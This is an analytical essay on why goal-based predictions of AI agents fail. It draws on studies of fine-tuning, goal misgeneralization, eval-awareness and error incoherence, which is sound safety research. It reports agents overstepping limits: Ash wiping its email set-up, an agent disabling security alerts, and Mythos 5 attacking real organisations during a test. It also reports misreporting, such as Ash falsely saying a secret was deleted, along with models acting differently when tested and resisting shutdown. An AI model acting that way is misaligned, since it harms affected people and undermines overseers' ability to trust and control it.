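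Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Alignment Forecasting*. They wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given kind of misbehaviour. They scored each forecaster by how often it rated a case where the misbehaviour increased above a case where it did not, so guessing would score 0.5. Seventeen leading models, asked directly, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast the effects of training on themselves did slightly worse than chance.

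A more structured method scored 0.80 on unseen models and datasets. An AI reader rated how coherently the training data taught each kind of misbehaviour, meaning whether a model would learn it as a trait rather than as scattered mistakes. A simple statistical formula combined these ratings with how often each misbehaviour had emerged before and how often the model already showed it. The formula relied mostly on the highest coherence rating, which roughly measures whether the examples look like the work of a bad character.

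So the repair has some predictive value when someone applies it systematically. The first forecast failed because it assumed that training on code would change only the model's skill. The improved forecast still describes an agent, but one whose character training can change. That forecast is far from precise, and Chen and colleagues measured misbehaviour with multiple-choice questions, which may not match what models do in conversation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that using a different judge or threshold on the same answers can substantially change the measured rate of misalignment, and that this rate does not separate hostility from a general loss of ability. A forecaster who correctly expects the Assistant to become more malicious could therefore be wrong about how often the tests will show it.

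## Actions in unfamiliar situations: why a known goal does not settle the next act

When developers fine-tune a model, observers know when to expect a change in its character. But an agent can also surprise people without being retrained, when it meets a situation that is out of distribution, meaning unlike those in which developers trained it or people observed it. This happens often to agents that work with email, files and several people, since no training set covers every combination of these.

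In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents this kind of access for two weeks in February. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging, stored memory and tools. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an owner, an email account, a place on a chat server and a virtual machine where it could run commands freely. Each could also rewrite its own instructions. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes to try to break them.

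The study's cases show what such agents can do, but not how they usually behave. It describes individual cases without estimating how often agents fail, and it let several people use one agent, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against.

### An agent that wiped its own email

One of the agents, Ash, belonged to a researcher called Chris. Another researcher, Natalie, gave Ash a made-up password to keep secret and later asked it to delete the email about it. If Ash's goals were to help Natalie and look after Chris's interests, we would expect it to delete only that email. If it could not, it might say so or suggest that she change the password.

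Ash had no tool for deleting messages. It said it could reset its whole email set-up, which it called the "nuclear" option, and checked again after Natalie approved. It then wiped the set-up on its own machine and lost access to its mail. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the message on the email provider's website. Chris had to reinstall the email software by hand.

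Ash may have acted as its goal predicts, but on a false belief. If it believed that the message existed only on its own machine, wiping the machine's email would have seemed a drastic but effective way to delete it, and the false report would have been an honest mistake. If this explanation is right, an agent that knows where the message is stored should look for another way to delete it, but nobody tested that.

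Ash's behaviour the next day counts against another possible explanation, that it cared more about the secret than about Chris's access to email. When Chris asked it to post about what had happened, Ash wrote a long public account that revealed the secret's existence, which is odd for an agent that had just given up its email to protect the secret.

Shapira and colleagues compare the case to the frame problem in AI, a classic difficulty in which early rule-based programs needed countless explicit rules about what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged. In their view, Ash similarly failed to realise that its owner would also lose the use of the email. But Ash called the option "nuclear" and asked for confirmation, so it seems to have recognised that the step was drastic. Its mistake may have been thinking that Natalie could approve the step, when Chris would bear the loss.

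Shapira and colleagues gave an agent a more ordinary instruction, to check its email and respond when appropriate. The agent kept replying to emails it had already answered, though a human assistant would know without being told that one reply is enough. The researchers had the agent devise a way to track its replies, and eventually limited it to unread messages.

The agents could sometimes tell when to stop. When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed, it checked at growing intervals for about three minutes and then stopped. But when the researcher asked it to monitor a file that it was also updating, it started two programs that would run forever and said the setup was complete. Both responses are consistent with Ash wanting to do what people ask, so knowing that goal is not enough to predict in which case it will stop.

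An agent can also apply an instruction more widely than the user meant. Infobae's news report *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case inside OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from a monitoring system, so it switched off security alerts. An observer who correctly believed that the agent's goal was to obey could still have failed to predict this, because the agent interpreted the instruction differently than the observer did.

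### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers had already studied a simpler failure of this kind in a video game. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for success, and the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. Anyone watching would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the coin.

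When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still played skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" had required the same moves in every training level, so neither the rewards nor the agent's past behaviour could distinguish the two goals. Attributing the second goal to the agent instead of the first correctly predicts that, on new levels, it will usually run past the coin wherever it is.

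A forecast that assumes the wrong goal can still look fairly successful. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way collected the coin in 59% of levels after the researchers moved it. A baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, so the trained agent's result is weak evidence that it was seeking the coin. The small difference could mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. Presumably both agents often ran into the coin on their way.

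More varied training makes the problem less likely. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels, the agent learned to seek coins anywhere in a level. Even with this modest variation, the two goals required different moves. Someone who knows where the coins were during training can therefore judge which goal the agent is likely to have learned, and so how far to trust the forecast.

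The CoinRun forecast failed because observers had identified the wrong goal. But even an observer who knew the goal for certain, and knew that the agent was good at pursuing it, could not predict what it would do in every new situation.

### What past behaviour can rule out

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind proved that this is false. They considered an agent that always chooses what it believes is best. They assumed that the observer knows the agent's utility, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well things have gone by the agent's standards, so the observer is uncertain only about the agent's beliefs.

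The agent's beliefs come from its world model, which Bellot and colleagues represent as a structural causal model. This is a list of variables with a rule for how each one depends on others and on hidden factors, plus a probability for each hidden factor. Such a model gives the likelihood of different outcomes, and it also gives what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a certain value. The agent follows whichever policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing decisions from what it sees) gives the highest expected utility $Y$ according to its world model:

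$$\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\widehat{P}}\big[\,Y \mid do(\pi)\,\big]$$

The hat on $P$ marks the agent's own probabilities. Bellot and colleagues require the model only to fit the agent's behaviour and make no claim about what goes on inside the agent, so their theory is a mathematical version of the intentional stance.

They next assume that the agent is grounded, which means that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the setting where people have observed it. If $V$ stands for all the variables and $d$ for a decision, then

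$$\widehat{P}_d(V) = P_d(V) \quad \text{for every } d.$$

This assumption is generous because it rules out false beliefs about what happens in the familiar setting. An observer with enough data can therefore predict what the agent will do there.

Now suppose the setting changes so that something forces the variables $Z$ to take the value $z$, which Bellot and colleagues write as $do(z)$. Many world models may fit everything seen so far but make different predictions about the new setting. The agent is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it would be a mistake under all of these models. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision except one.

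To rule out a decision $d^*$, the observer needs an alternative $d$ that the agent must prefer. The preference gap $\Delta_{d>d^*}$ is the expected utility of $d$ minus that of $d^*$ in the new setting, according to the agent's world model. If the smallest possible gap is above zero, the agent will not choose $d^*$.

Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for an agent that sees the context $c$. For each decision $d$, let $q_d$ be the share of past cases under $d$ that had both the context $c$ and $Z=z$, and let $m_d$ be the average utility in those cases. Let $u_d$ be the share of past cases under $d$ in which $Z$ had some other value. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if, for some pair of decisions,

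$$\frac{m_d\,q_d}{q_d+u_d} \;>\; \frac{m_{d^*}\,q_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+u_{d^*}}.$$

$u_d$ and $u_{d^*}$ count cases in which nobody has seen what would have happened if $Z$ had been forced to be $z$. The left-hand fraction gives $d$ the worst possible outcome in all of these cases, and the right-hand fraction gives $d^*$ the best possible outcome. If $d$ still comes out ahead, $d^*$ cannot be better under any world model that fits the data. Otherwise, $d$ is better under one such model and $d^*$ is better under another.

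### Two treatments and two world models

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure $Z$ is 0 or 1, and the result $Y$ is 1 if the patient does well and 0 otherwise. Patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in unrecorded ways such as fitness. Types 1 and 4 have $Z=1$, and the others have $Z=0$. The AI's goal is for as many patients as possible to do well, and it has the frequency of each combination of blood pressure and result under each treatment.

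A hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at 1 for everyone. Most people would predict that the AI will choose treatment 1, because that treatment has worked for 60% of patients, compared with 40% for treatment 0. Among patients whose blood pressure was already 1, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time.

But patients whose blood pressure is naturally 1 may differ from the rest in other ways, so their results may not carry over to patients who reach 1 only because of a drug. The table shows two world models, A and B, that make the same predictions about everything anyone has observed. Each entry gives the result under treatment 0, then under treatment 1.

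| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual results (both models) | Blood pressure fixed at 1, model A | Blood pressure fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

The second drug makes no difference to types 1 and 4, so the models must match on them. They differ on types 2, 3 and 5. An AI with model A expects a utility of 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 1. With model B it expects 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0, so it chooses treatment 0. The AI's goal, competence and past behaviour are the same in both cases.

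To find the limits of the AI's preference, take the patients in two groups. The 40% whose blood pressure was already 1 contribute 0.4 to the expected utility of treatment 1 and 0.2 to that of treatment 0. Among the other 60%, let $a$ be the share of all patients who would do well under treatment 1 once the drug fixes their blood pressure, and let $b$ be the same share for treatment 0. Past results do not constrain either number, so each can be anything from 0 to 0.6. The preference gap is

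$$\Delta_{1>0} = (0.4 + a) - (0.2 + b).$$

The gap is smallest when $a=0$ and $b=0.6$, as in Model B, which gives $0.4-0.8=-0.4$. The gap in the other direction, $\Delta_{0>1}$, is smallest when $a=0.6$ and $b=0$, which gives $0.2-1.0=-0.8$. Theorem 1 gives the same two numbers because both denominators equal 1 when there is no context $c$.

The observer could rule out treatment 0 only if the smallest value of $\Delta_{1>0}$ were above zero, and treatment 1 only if the smallest value of $\Delta_{0>1}$ were above zero. These values are −0.4 and −0.8, so the AI is not even weakly predictable. The observer learns something from the AI's past behaviour, since both values would be −1 without any data, but not enough to exclude either treatment.

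The result depends on how unusual the new setting is. Suppose a share $p$ of all patients had a natural blood pressure of 1 and, as before, treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half. The smallest possible value of $\Delta_{1>0}$ would be $p - 0.5p - (1-p)$, or $1.5p-1$, which is above zero when $p$ is more than two-thirds. The observer could then be certain that the AI would choose treatment 1. Forecasts are safer when the new setting resembles a common case in the old one, and the observer can use the theorem to calculate exactly how common that case has to be.

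Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about the familiar setting are slightly wrong, the limits in one calculation widen from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They can widen further if the AI pursues something that only correlates with the patient's health. If the observer knows nothing about the AI's real goal, they fall to −1. They also fall to −1 if everyone knows that blood pressure will work differently in the new setting but nobody knows how. Watching the AI in several settings narrows the limits, and so does knowing something about which variables affect which.

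### Missing beliefs, or no agent at all

A system may therefore still be an agent even if an observer wrongly predicts what it will do in a new setting. If the observer predicts treatment 1 and the AI chooses treatment 0, the AI may be acting sensibly on a belief about blood pressure that nothing in its past behaviour could have revealed. The observer can then explain the choice by attributing that belief to the AI, without revising the goal. The rival explanations of resistance to shutdown were harder to separate because the AI's goal was also in doubt.

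This defence could become as empty as the claim that a lectern wants to stay put, but the theorem prevents that in some cases. Suppose 90% of patients had a natural blood pressure of 1, so that treatment 1 would be better by at least 0.35 under every permitted world model. If the AI still chose treatment 0, no belief about the new setting could explain that choice. The observer would have to conclude that the AI had a different goal, was wrong about the familiar setting or did not choose what it believed was best.

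The theorem concerns only what an observer can prove, and an observer may still have good reason to think one world model more likely than another. Model B fits the data as well as model A, but a doctor might find it far less plausible that treatment 1 would stop working for patients of type 2 and treatment 0 would start working. An observer who knows what the AI has read, or how it was trained, can use that to judge which world model it probably has. People face the same logical problem with one another, yet they predict each other in new situations all the time because they can assume that others have had similar experiences and learn from them in similar ways. It is much less clear what to assume about a language model.

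Some AI safety researchers are more sceptical. They argue that if being an agent just means that the intentional stance predicts a system well, then the evidence that a system is an agent comes from situations people have already seen, and it gives no reason to expect the stance to keep working in new ones. This objection matters for AI risk, where people often argue that a system with the wrong goal will do something new and catastrophic. The researchers say that this forecast needs support from something other than the intentional stance, such as details of the mechanism, trends across many systems or knowledge of what training tends to produce.

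The proof by Bellot and colleagues does not answer this objection, because it assumes that the agent keeps maximising the same utility in the new setting, and an actual system might not. For example, jailbroken models sometimes comply with requests that they still register as harmful, and nobody has found a belief that explains why they comply.

The sceptics seem right that past success is not enough to justify the forecast. In reply, observers can accept a description of the agent only if it also predicts well in new settings. To find such a description, they will probably need to know something about the mechanism or the training, but it can still be about goals and beliefs. In CoinRun, for example, observers who knew the positions of the coins could tell which goal to expect.

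### Believing that a situation is a test

Observers of current models often need to know whether a model believes it is being tested. The model's written reasoning may reveal this, but according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that more capable models are better at spotting made-up data and obstacles that look designed to provoke a certain behaviour. A test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may therefore seem artificial to the next.

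Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a test and in similar situations in real use. Infobae reports that the models respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, even though they mentioned being tested far more often there. One might instead expect models to behave better when they think someone is testing them.

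The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when their reasoning correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their way. A model trying to do well has a reason to ignore a genuine warning that it mistakes for a trick, so its failure makes sense once the observer knows what it believed.

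Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them an incorrect one lowered it. This supports the explanation in terms of belief, but telling a model that the test is about respecting warnings also strongly hints that it should respect them. A better check would give the model evidence that the warning is genuine without mentioning the purpose of the test, much as digital signatures let coding agents confirm that a request to stop came from the operator.

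Simply mentioning a test may have more effect on some newer models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying the task belonged to a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but by Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, as they come from a few days' work on one artificial task. If they hold up, forecasts of Fable 5.2's behavior will have to account for whether it believes it is being tested, which hardly mattered for Fable 5.1.

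But believing they are in a test does not explain everything that models do in tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. From this goal, one would expect the model to attack the simulated network, but in nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

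Mythos 5 may have thought those people were part of the simulation, which would explain its actions. When the incident became public in August, UK AISI's researchers did not know how far this was true, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later investigated by placing the model in simulated copies of the exercise. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as this explanation predicts, but it gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

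The repair therefore fails some of its new cases, unless the model believes one thing when it answers questions and another when it acts. Järviniemi and colleagues discuss the problem as motivated reasoning, in which someone reaches a conclusion because it suits them. If that is right, the model was already set on the attack and adopted the belief that they were simulated afterward, as an excuse. Models from other companies produced similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that the situation is not real.

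## Measuring how much of a model's error is consistent enough to reflect a goal

Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its exercise in nine of 43 runs, so an observer who saw only one run could easily have misjudged its usual behavior. Repeated runs also help explain failures. A model that fails the same way every time may have a goal or belief that the original forecast left out, while one stable goal is unlikely to explain failures that differ each time.

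In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a model's error is consistent in this way. The title comes from a theory that one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, proposed in 2023, that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently. On this theory, advanced AI might be a "hot mess" rather than relentlessly pursuing the wrong goal, and its failures would look more like industrial accidents than plots.

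### Bias and variance

The method is to give a model the same question many times and compare its answers with the correct one. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct answer, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. Let $y$ be a list with a 1 for the correct option and a 0 for every other option, let $f$ be the same kind of list for the model's answer in one run, and let $\bar f$ be the average of $f$ over all runs. Then

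$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f-y\|^2}_{\text{error}} \;=\; \underbrace{\|\bar f-y\|^2}_{\text{bias}^2} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\|f-\bar f\|^2}_{\text{variance}},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over runs. The incoherence score is the share of the error that comes from variance, with both added up over all the questions:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum \text{variance}}{\sum \text{error}}.$$

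A score of 0 means the model gives the same answer to a question in every run, so it repeats any mistake it makes. A score of 1 means all of its error comes from variation between runs.

Suppose two models each answer ten questions with four options, many times over, and both are wrong 30% of the time. The steady model always gets the same three questions wrong and always picks the same wrong option. The erratic model can slip on any question, choosing the correct option in 70% of runs and each of the wrong ones in 10%. A wrong answer contributes 2 to the squared error (1 for the option it missed and 1 for the option it chose), so both models have an average error of 0.6. The steady model has no variance and scores 0. For the erratic model,

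$$\text{bias}^2 = 0.3^2 + 3\times 0.1^2 = 0.12, \qquad \text{variance} = 0.6-0.12 = 0.48,$$

so its score is 0.48/0.6, or 0.8.

The same numbers apply to predictions based on a model's goal. An observer who thinks both models want to answer correctly, and can, will always predict the correct option and be wrong 30% of the time for either model. The observer can learn which three mistakes the steady model makes and then predict it perfectly. For the erratic model, without information about the particular run, the observer's best prediction gives 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of the other three, which only reduces the error from 0.6 to 0.48. The score is therefore the share of the original prediction's error that remains after the best correction that treats every run alike. That correction might refer to a goal, but it could also be just a list of the model's usual mistakes.

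### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, all reasoning models from 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 real software problems (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They ran each question at least 30 times. In the science and general knowledge tests, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance there comes from the prompt rather than chance. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version of the score, but they report similar trends with the squared version above.

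The score was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer. This was true for every model and kind of task, although the steepness of the rise varied. On the software problems, o3-mini's score started lowest and rose fastest as the model took more actions, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly. On the science questions, Qwen3's score rose at nearly the same rate at every model size, even though the larger versions got more answers right.

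Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the trend. A commenter on the paper thought the result obvious, because harder tasks produce more slips and there is no reason to expect more consistent misbehaviour. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs had much higher scores than the shorter runs of the same question, though their accuracy was similar.

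This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions as the explanation, but it doesn't show that reasoning longer makes a model inconsistent. For many questions, a short argument can plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one could lead to any of them. Answers from longer runs would then vary more, no matter who was reasoning. A model may also reason longer in some runs because it is unsure.

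Another of their experiments supports the idea that longer reasoning is a symptom and does not itself cause incoherence. When they used the developers' settings to allow more reasoning, the models became more accurate, and all except Sonnet 4 became slightly less incoherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested a different kind of coherence in seven newer models: whether their probability estimates fit together as the laws of probability require. Wordings that made a model reason longer did not change how coherent its estimates were.

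A simpler reason to expect scatter in agents that take many actions is that the first mistake can come at any step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in software tasks an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step, but 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If the 3% rate held at every step, an agent would have about a 22% chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake. Two runs with the same goal could therefore end very differently because the first mistake came at step 5 in one and step 45 in the other, and an observer who knows the goal can't predict when that mistake will come.

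### Bigger models

The results for model size are much less clear. On the general knowledge questions, larger versions of Qwen3 made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors were also more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones consistency stayed level or fell, a trend Hägele and colleagues call noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models showed no fall in consistency on the hardest questions.

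Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) from scratch, with between about 47,000 and 5 million weights. The networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions, so the researchers knew the intended goal exactly. Each network then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks ended closer to the lowest point on average, but the scatter of their end points shrank more slowly than their bias. They conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

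Sohl-Dickstein's earlier survey provides a third line of evidence. One group of people ranked 60 animals, humans, AI models and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower on coherence. The survey had 15 participants, and it shows more about how people use the words "intelligence" and "coherence" than about how AI systems fail.

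Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a problem with the score that could produce the rise with size by itself. In the logarithmic version, all the error on a question counts as variance whenever the model's most common answer is correct. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine therefore scores 1.000, while a model that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. Over a whole test, the score is roughly

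$$\frac{\text{answers that differ from the model's usual answer}}{\text{answers that are wrong}}.$$

Suppose a small model gives 1,000 answers, of which 680 are wrong and 80 differ from its usual answer to the question. Its score is 80/680, or about 0.12. A larger model also gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong and 50 differ from its usual answer, so its score is 50/100, or 0.5. The larger model departs from its usual answer less often, but its score is about four times as high because it makes far fewer consistent mistakes.

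Graham and colleagues applied four more conventional measures to the original data, including how often two answers to the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the general knowledge questions, all four fell from the smallest to the largest model in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The result was the same on the science questions. So larger models were more consistent overall, even where a larger share of their remaining error was scatter. Only that larger share supports the hot mess theory, and it doesn't mean that larger models behave more erratically.

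Hägele and colleagues have since revised their account. In a summary for Anthropic's alignment blog, they call the effect of length their most robust finding and describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent.

### Whether a consistent error reflects a goal

LessWrong user RobertM made the best-known criticisms in the post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One is that the score does not measure incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model would count as perfectly coherent if it gave the same answer to every question, while an excellent model would count as incoherent if its few tiny errors were random. One of the paper's authors agreed in the comments that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and the revised paper says "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

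RobertM also argues that a consistent error can come from lack of ability. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment missed the lowest point because they could not follow the path, and nobody supposes that they had a different goal. Llama-3.1-8B's mistake about 9.8 and 9.11 is a clearer example. In one format the model made it in every run, so the error had no variance, but no goal explains it. A low score therefore shows that a failure is predictable, but it does not show that a goal caused it.

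A high score doesn't rule out a goal either. Graham and colleagues point out that a perfectly coherent agent may give varying answers because the question is ambiguous or because it doesn't care which answer it gives. Ambiguity may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro allowed its own shutdown in some runs and not in others, and clearer instructions removed the variation. But *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that agents may behave inconsistently even when the task is well specified, perhaps because they choose a different plan each time. Another commenter on RobertM's post objected that randomising is sometimes the best strategy, as in many games, so a superb player could look incoherent.

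The score is also poor at identifying a rare but consistent failure. Suppose a model behaves well in 90% of runs and takes the same harmful action in the other 10%. Under the squared version, it scores 0.90. If its failures were instead spread evenly over three unrelated harmful actions, it would score 0.93. An observer would want to explain these two models very differently, but their scores are nearly the same. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* makes the related criticism that the score combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

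Sohl-Dickstein replied to RobertM that the score is meant to describe what kind of errors a model makes, not how many it makes. Developers work hard to reduce the number of errors but do little to change the mix of bias and variance. He accepted that a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as coherent. But he thought a powerful model with almost no bias and slightly more variance would be much better than the reverse, because any unwanted goal it pursued would change from one run to the next. He made an exception for models that developers had trained toward a bad goal. He also expects measured trends to predict the failures of future systems better than thought experiments do.

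A commenter defending the paper argued that a capable system with the wrong goal should fail consistently, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin to the end of the level. If a model's errors are mostly inconsistent, that is some evidence against this kind of failure, which is a good reason to take the measurements seriously.

The strength of the evidence depends on whether the tests would reveal such a goal. Sohl-Dickstein says a model secretly pursuing its own ends would show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted. RobertM answers that such a model would behave well while people were measuring it. RobertM seems right about these tests, since a model with a hidden goal would usually have no reason to get a chemistry question wrong. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a well-defined correct result, which limits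 what it can show about hidden or open-ended goals.

### Forecasting one run and forecasting many

Later studies have tested newer models for consistency, though with different measures. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of a set of research and customer service tasks. An agent that succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs at a task has a consistency of $(2p-1)^2$ on that task, which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. But a weak model can score high by failing every time, so this comparison counts less against large models than it seems to. As the research tasks got harder, consistency rose for some models and fell for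 others, so these results don't simply repeat the finding about length.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents tended to use similar kinds of action across runs, but in different orders. This is roughly what we would expect if goal-level predictions are right about what an agent is trying to do but leave out the details.

An observer can forecast a model's average behaviour even when it varies between runs. Suppose an agent fixes a certain bug in 70% of runs. A forecast that it will fix the bug in any given run will be wrong 30% of the time, and knowing the agent's goal better won't help if the failures are due to chance. But over 1,000 independent runs, the share of successes will usually fall within three percentage points of 70%. Hägele and colleagues found a similar effect when they averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question: the variance fell in inverse proportion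 to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same.

An average success rate can also hide how predictable an agent is on individual tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports on an agent, running on a Claude Sonnet model, that attempted 87 tasks five times each and succeeded in 19.3% of its attempts. It always succeeded at 12 tasks, always failed at 63 and had mixed results on the other 12. Someone who knew which tasks were in each group could have confidently predicted the result of a single run on 75 of the tasks. Those predictions may not hold for other runs, however. In a separate set of runs on 50 of the same tasks, with the same settings, the agent's scores varied on 46% of the tasks, compared with 25% of the full 87.

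A forecast of an average may also be accurate when there is no stable agent behind it. Researchers usually describe a model fine-tuned on insecure code by how often it gives hostile answers, and Graham and colleagues object that this rate can't distinguish one malicious character from a jumble of incompatible ones. They asked models 175 questions 20 times each, choosing questions for which neither ambiguity nor indifference would easily excuse a contradiction. Another AI model then sorted the answers into groups that a single agent could not sincerely hold together. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the effective number of positions the model takes on a question is

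$$e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. A version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code averaged about 2.4. When the researchers asked it 20 times who it was, it gave five incompatible accounts of itself. Another version, fine-tuned on harmless-looking facts that together fit Hitler's biography, was as likely to name Hitler when the user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who it was.

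These results weaken the explanation that narrow training gives the Assistant a new character, at least for these models. Damage to the model's abilities may explain some of the contradictions, since the insecure-code version also scored 16 percentage points lower on a school mathematics test. But the Hitler version's score on that test did not fall. An observer could still predict how often such a model will mention Hitler, but would be wrong to infer that it believes it is him.

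## What the failures have in common and where they differ

An observer who predicts an agent's action from its goal makes several assumptions, usually without stating them. The observer assumes that they have identified the goal correctly, that the agent knows what they think it knows, and that it can do what it tries to do. They also assume that the same character is acting throughout, that the wording of an input matters only through its meaning, and that repeated runs go much the same way. In each failure in the table, at least one of these assumptions was false.

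| Case | Goal-level prediction | What happened | Repair | Terms of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive jailbreak | Refuses a harmful request | Complied after a plausible story | It took the request to be harmless | Belief |
| Meaningless string | Refuses a harmful request | Complied, sometimes while registering the harm | The string weakens the internal signal for refusal | Mechanism |
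| 9.8 and 9.11 | Names the larger number | Wrong in one format, right in another | Attention in one layer works differently in the two formats | Mechanism |
| Goblins | Uses an occasional lively metaphor | Used the same creatures again and again | A training reward favoured them | Mechanism |
| Shop agent | Asks staff to make deliveries | Promised to deliver in person | The Assistant believed it was human | Belief, but nobody knows what triggered it |
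| Shutdown during a task | Lets operators switch it off | Often kept working | It wanted to finish and misjudged which instruction came first | Goal and belief |
| Insecure code | Writes worse code, otherwise unchanged | Sometimes gave hostile answers on other subjects | Training made a malicious character more likely | Character, but training explains when it appears |
| Email agent | Deletes one message | Wiped its own email set-up | It believed the message existed only there | Belief, untested |
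| Moved coin | Goes to the coin | Ran past it to the end of the level | Its goal was the right-hand end | Goal |
| Warnings in a test | Respects the warning | Ignored it more often than in real use | It took the warning for a planted trick | Belief |
| Hacking exercise | Stays inside the simulated network | Affected real organisations in some runs | It believed the targets were simulated | Belief, which fails in some new cases |
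| Question about disconnection | Gives a steady answer | Answered differently in nearly every run | Random sampling | Mechanism |

Eight of the twelve repairs mention goals, beliefs or a character that has them. That proportion doesn't show how common each kind of failure is, because researchers set out to find many of these cases. In most of these cases the system kept behaving in an orderly and often skilful way, which can tempt people to look for a goal behind every failure.

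### Which failures leave the agent description standing

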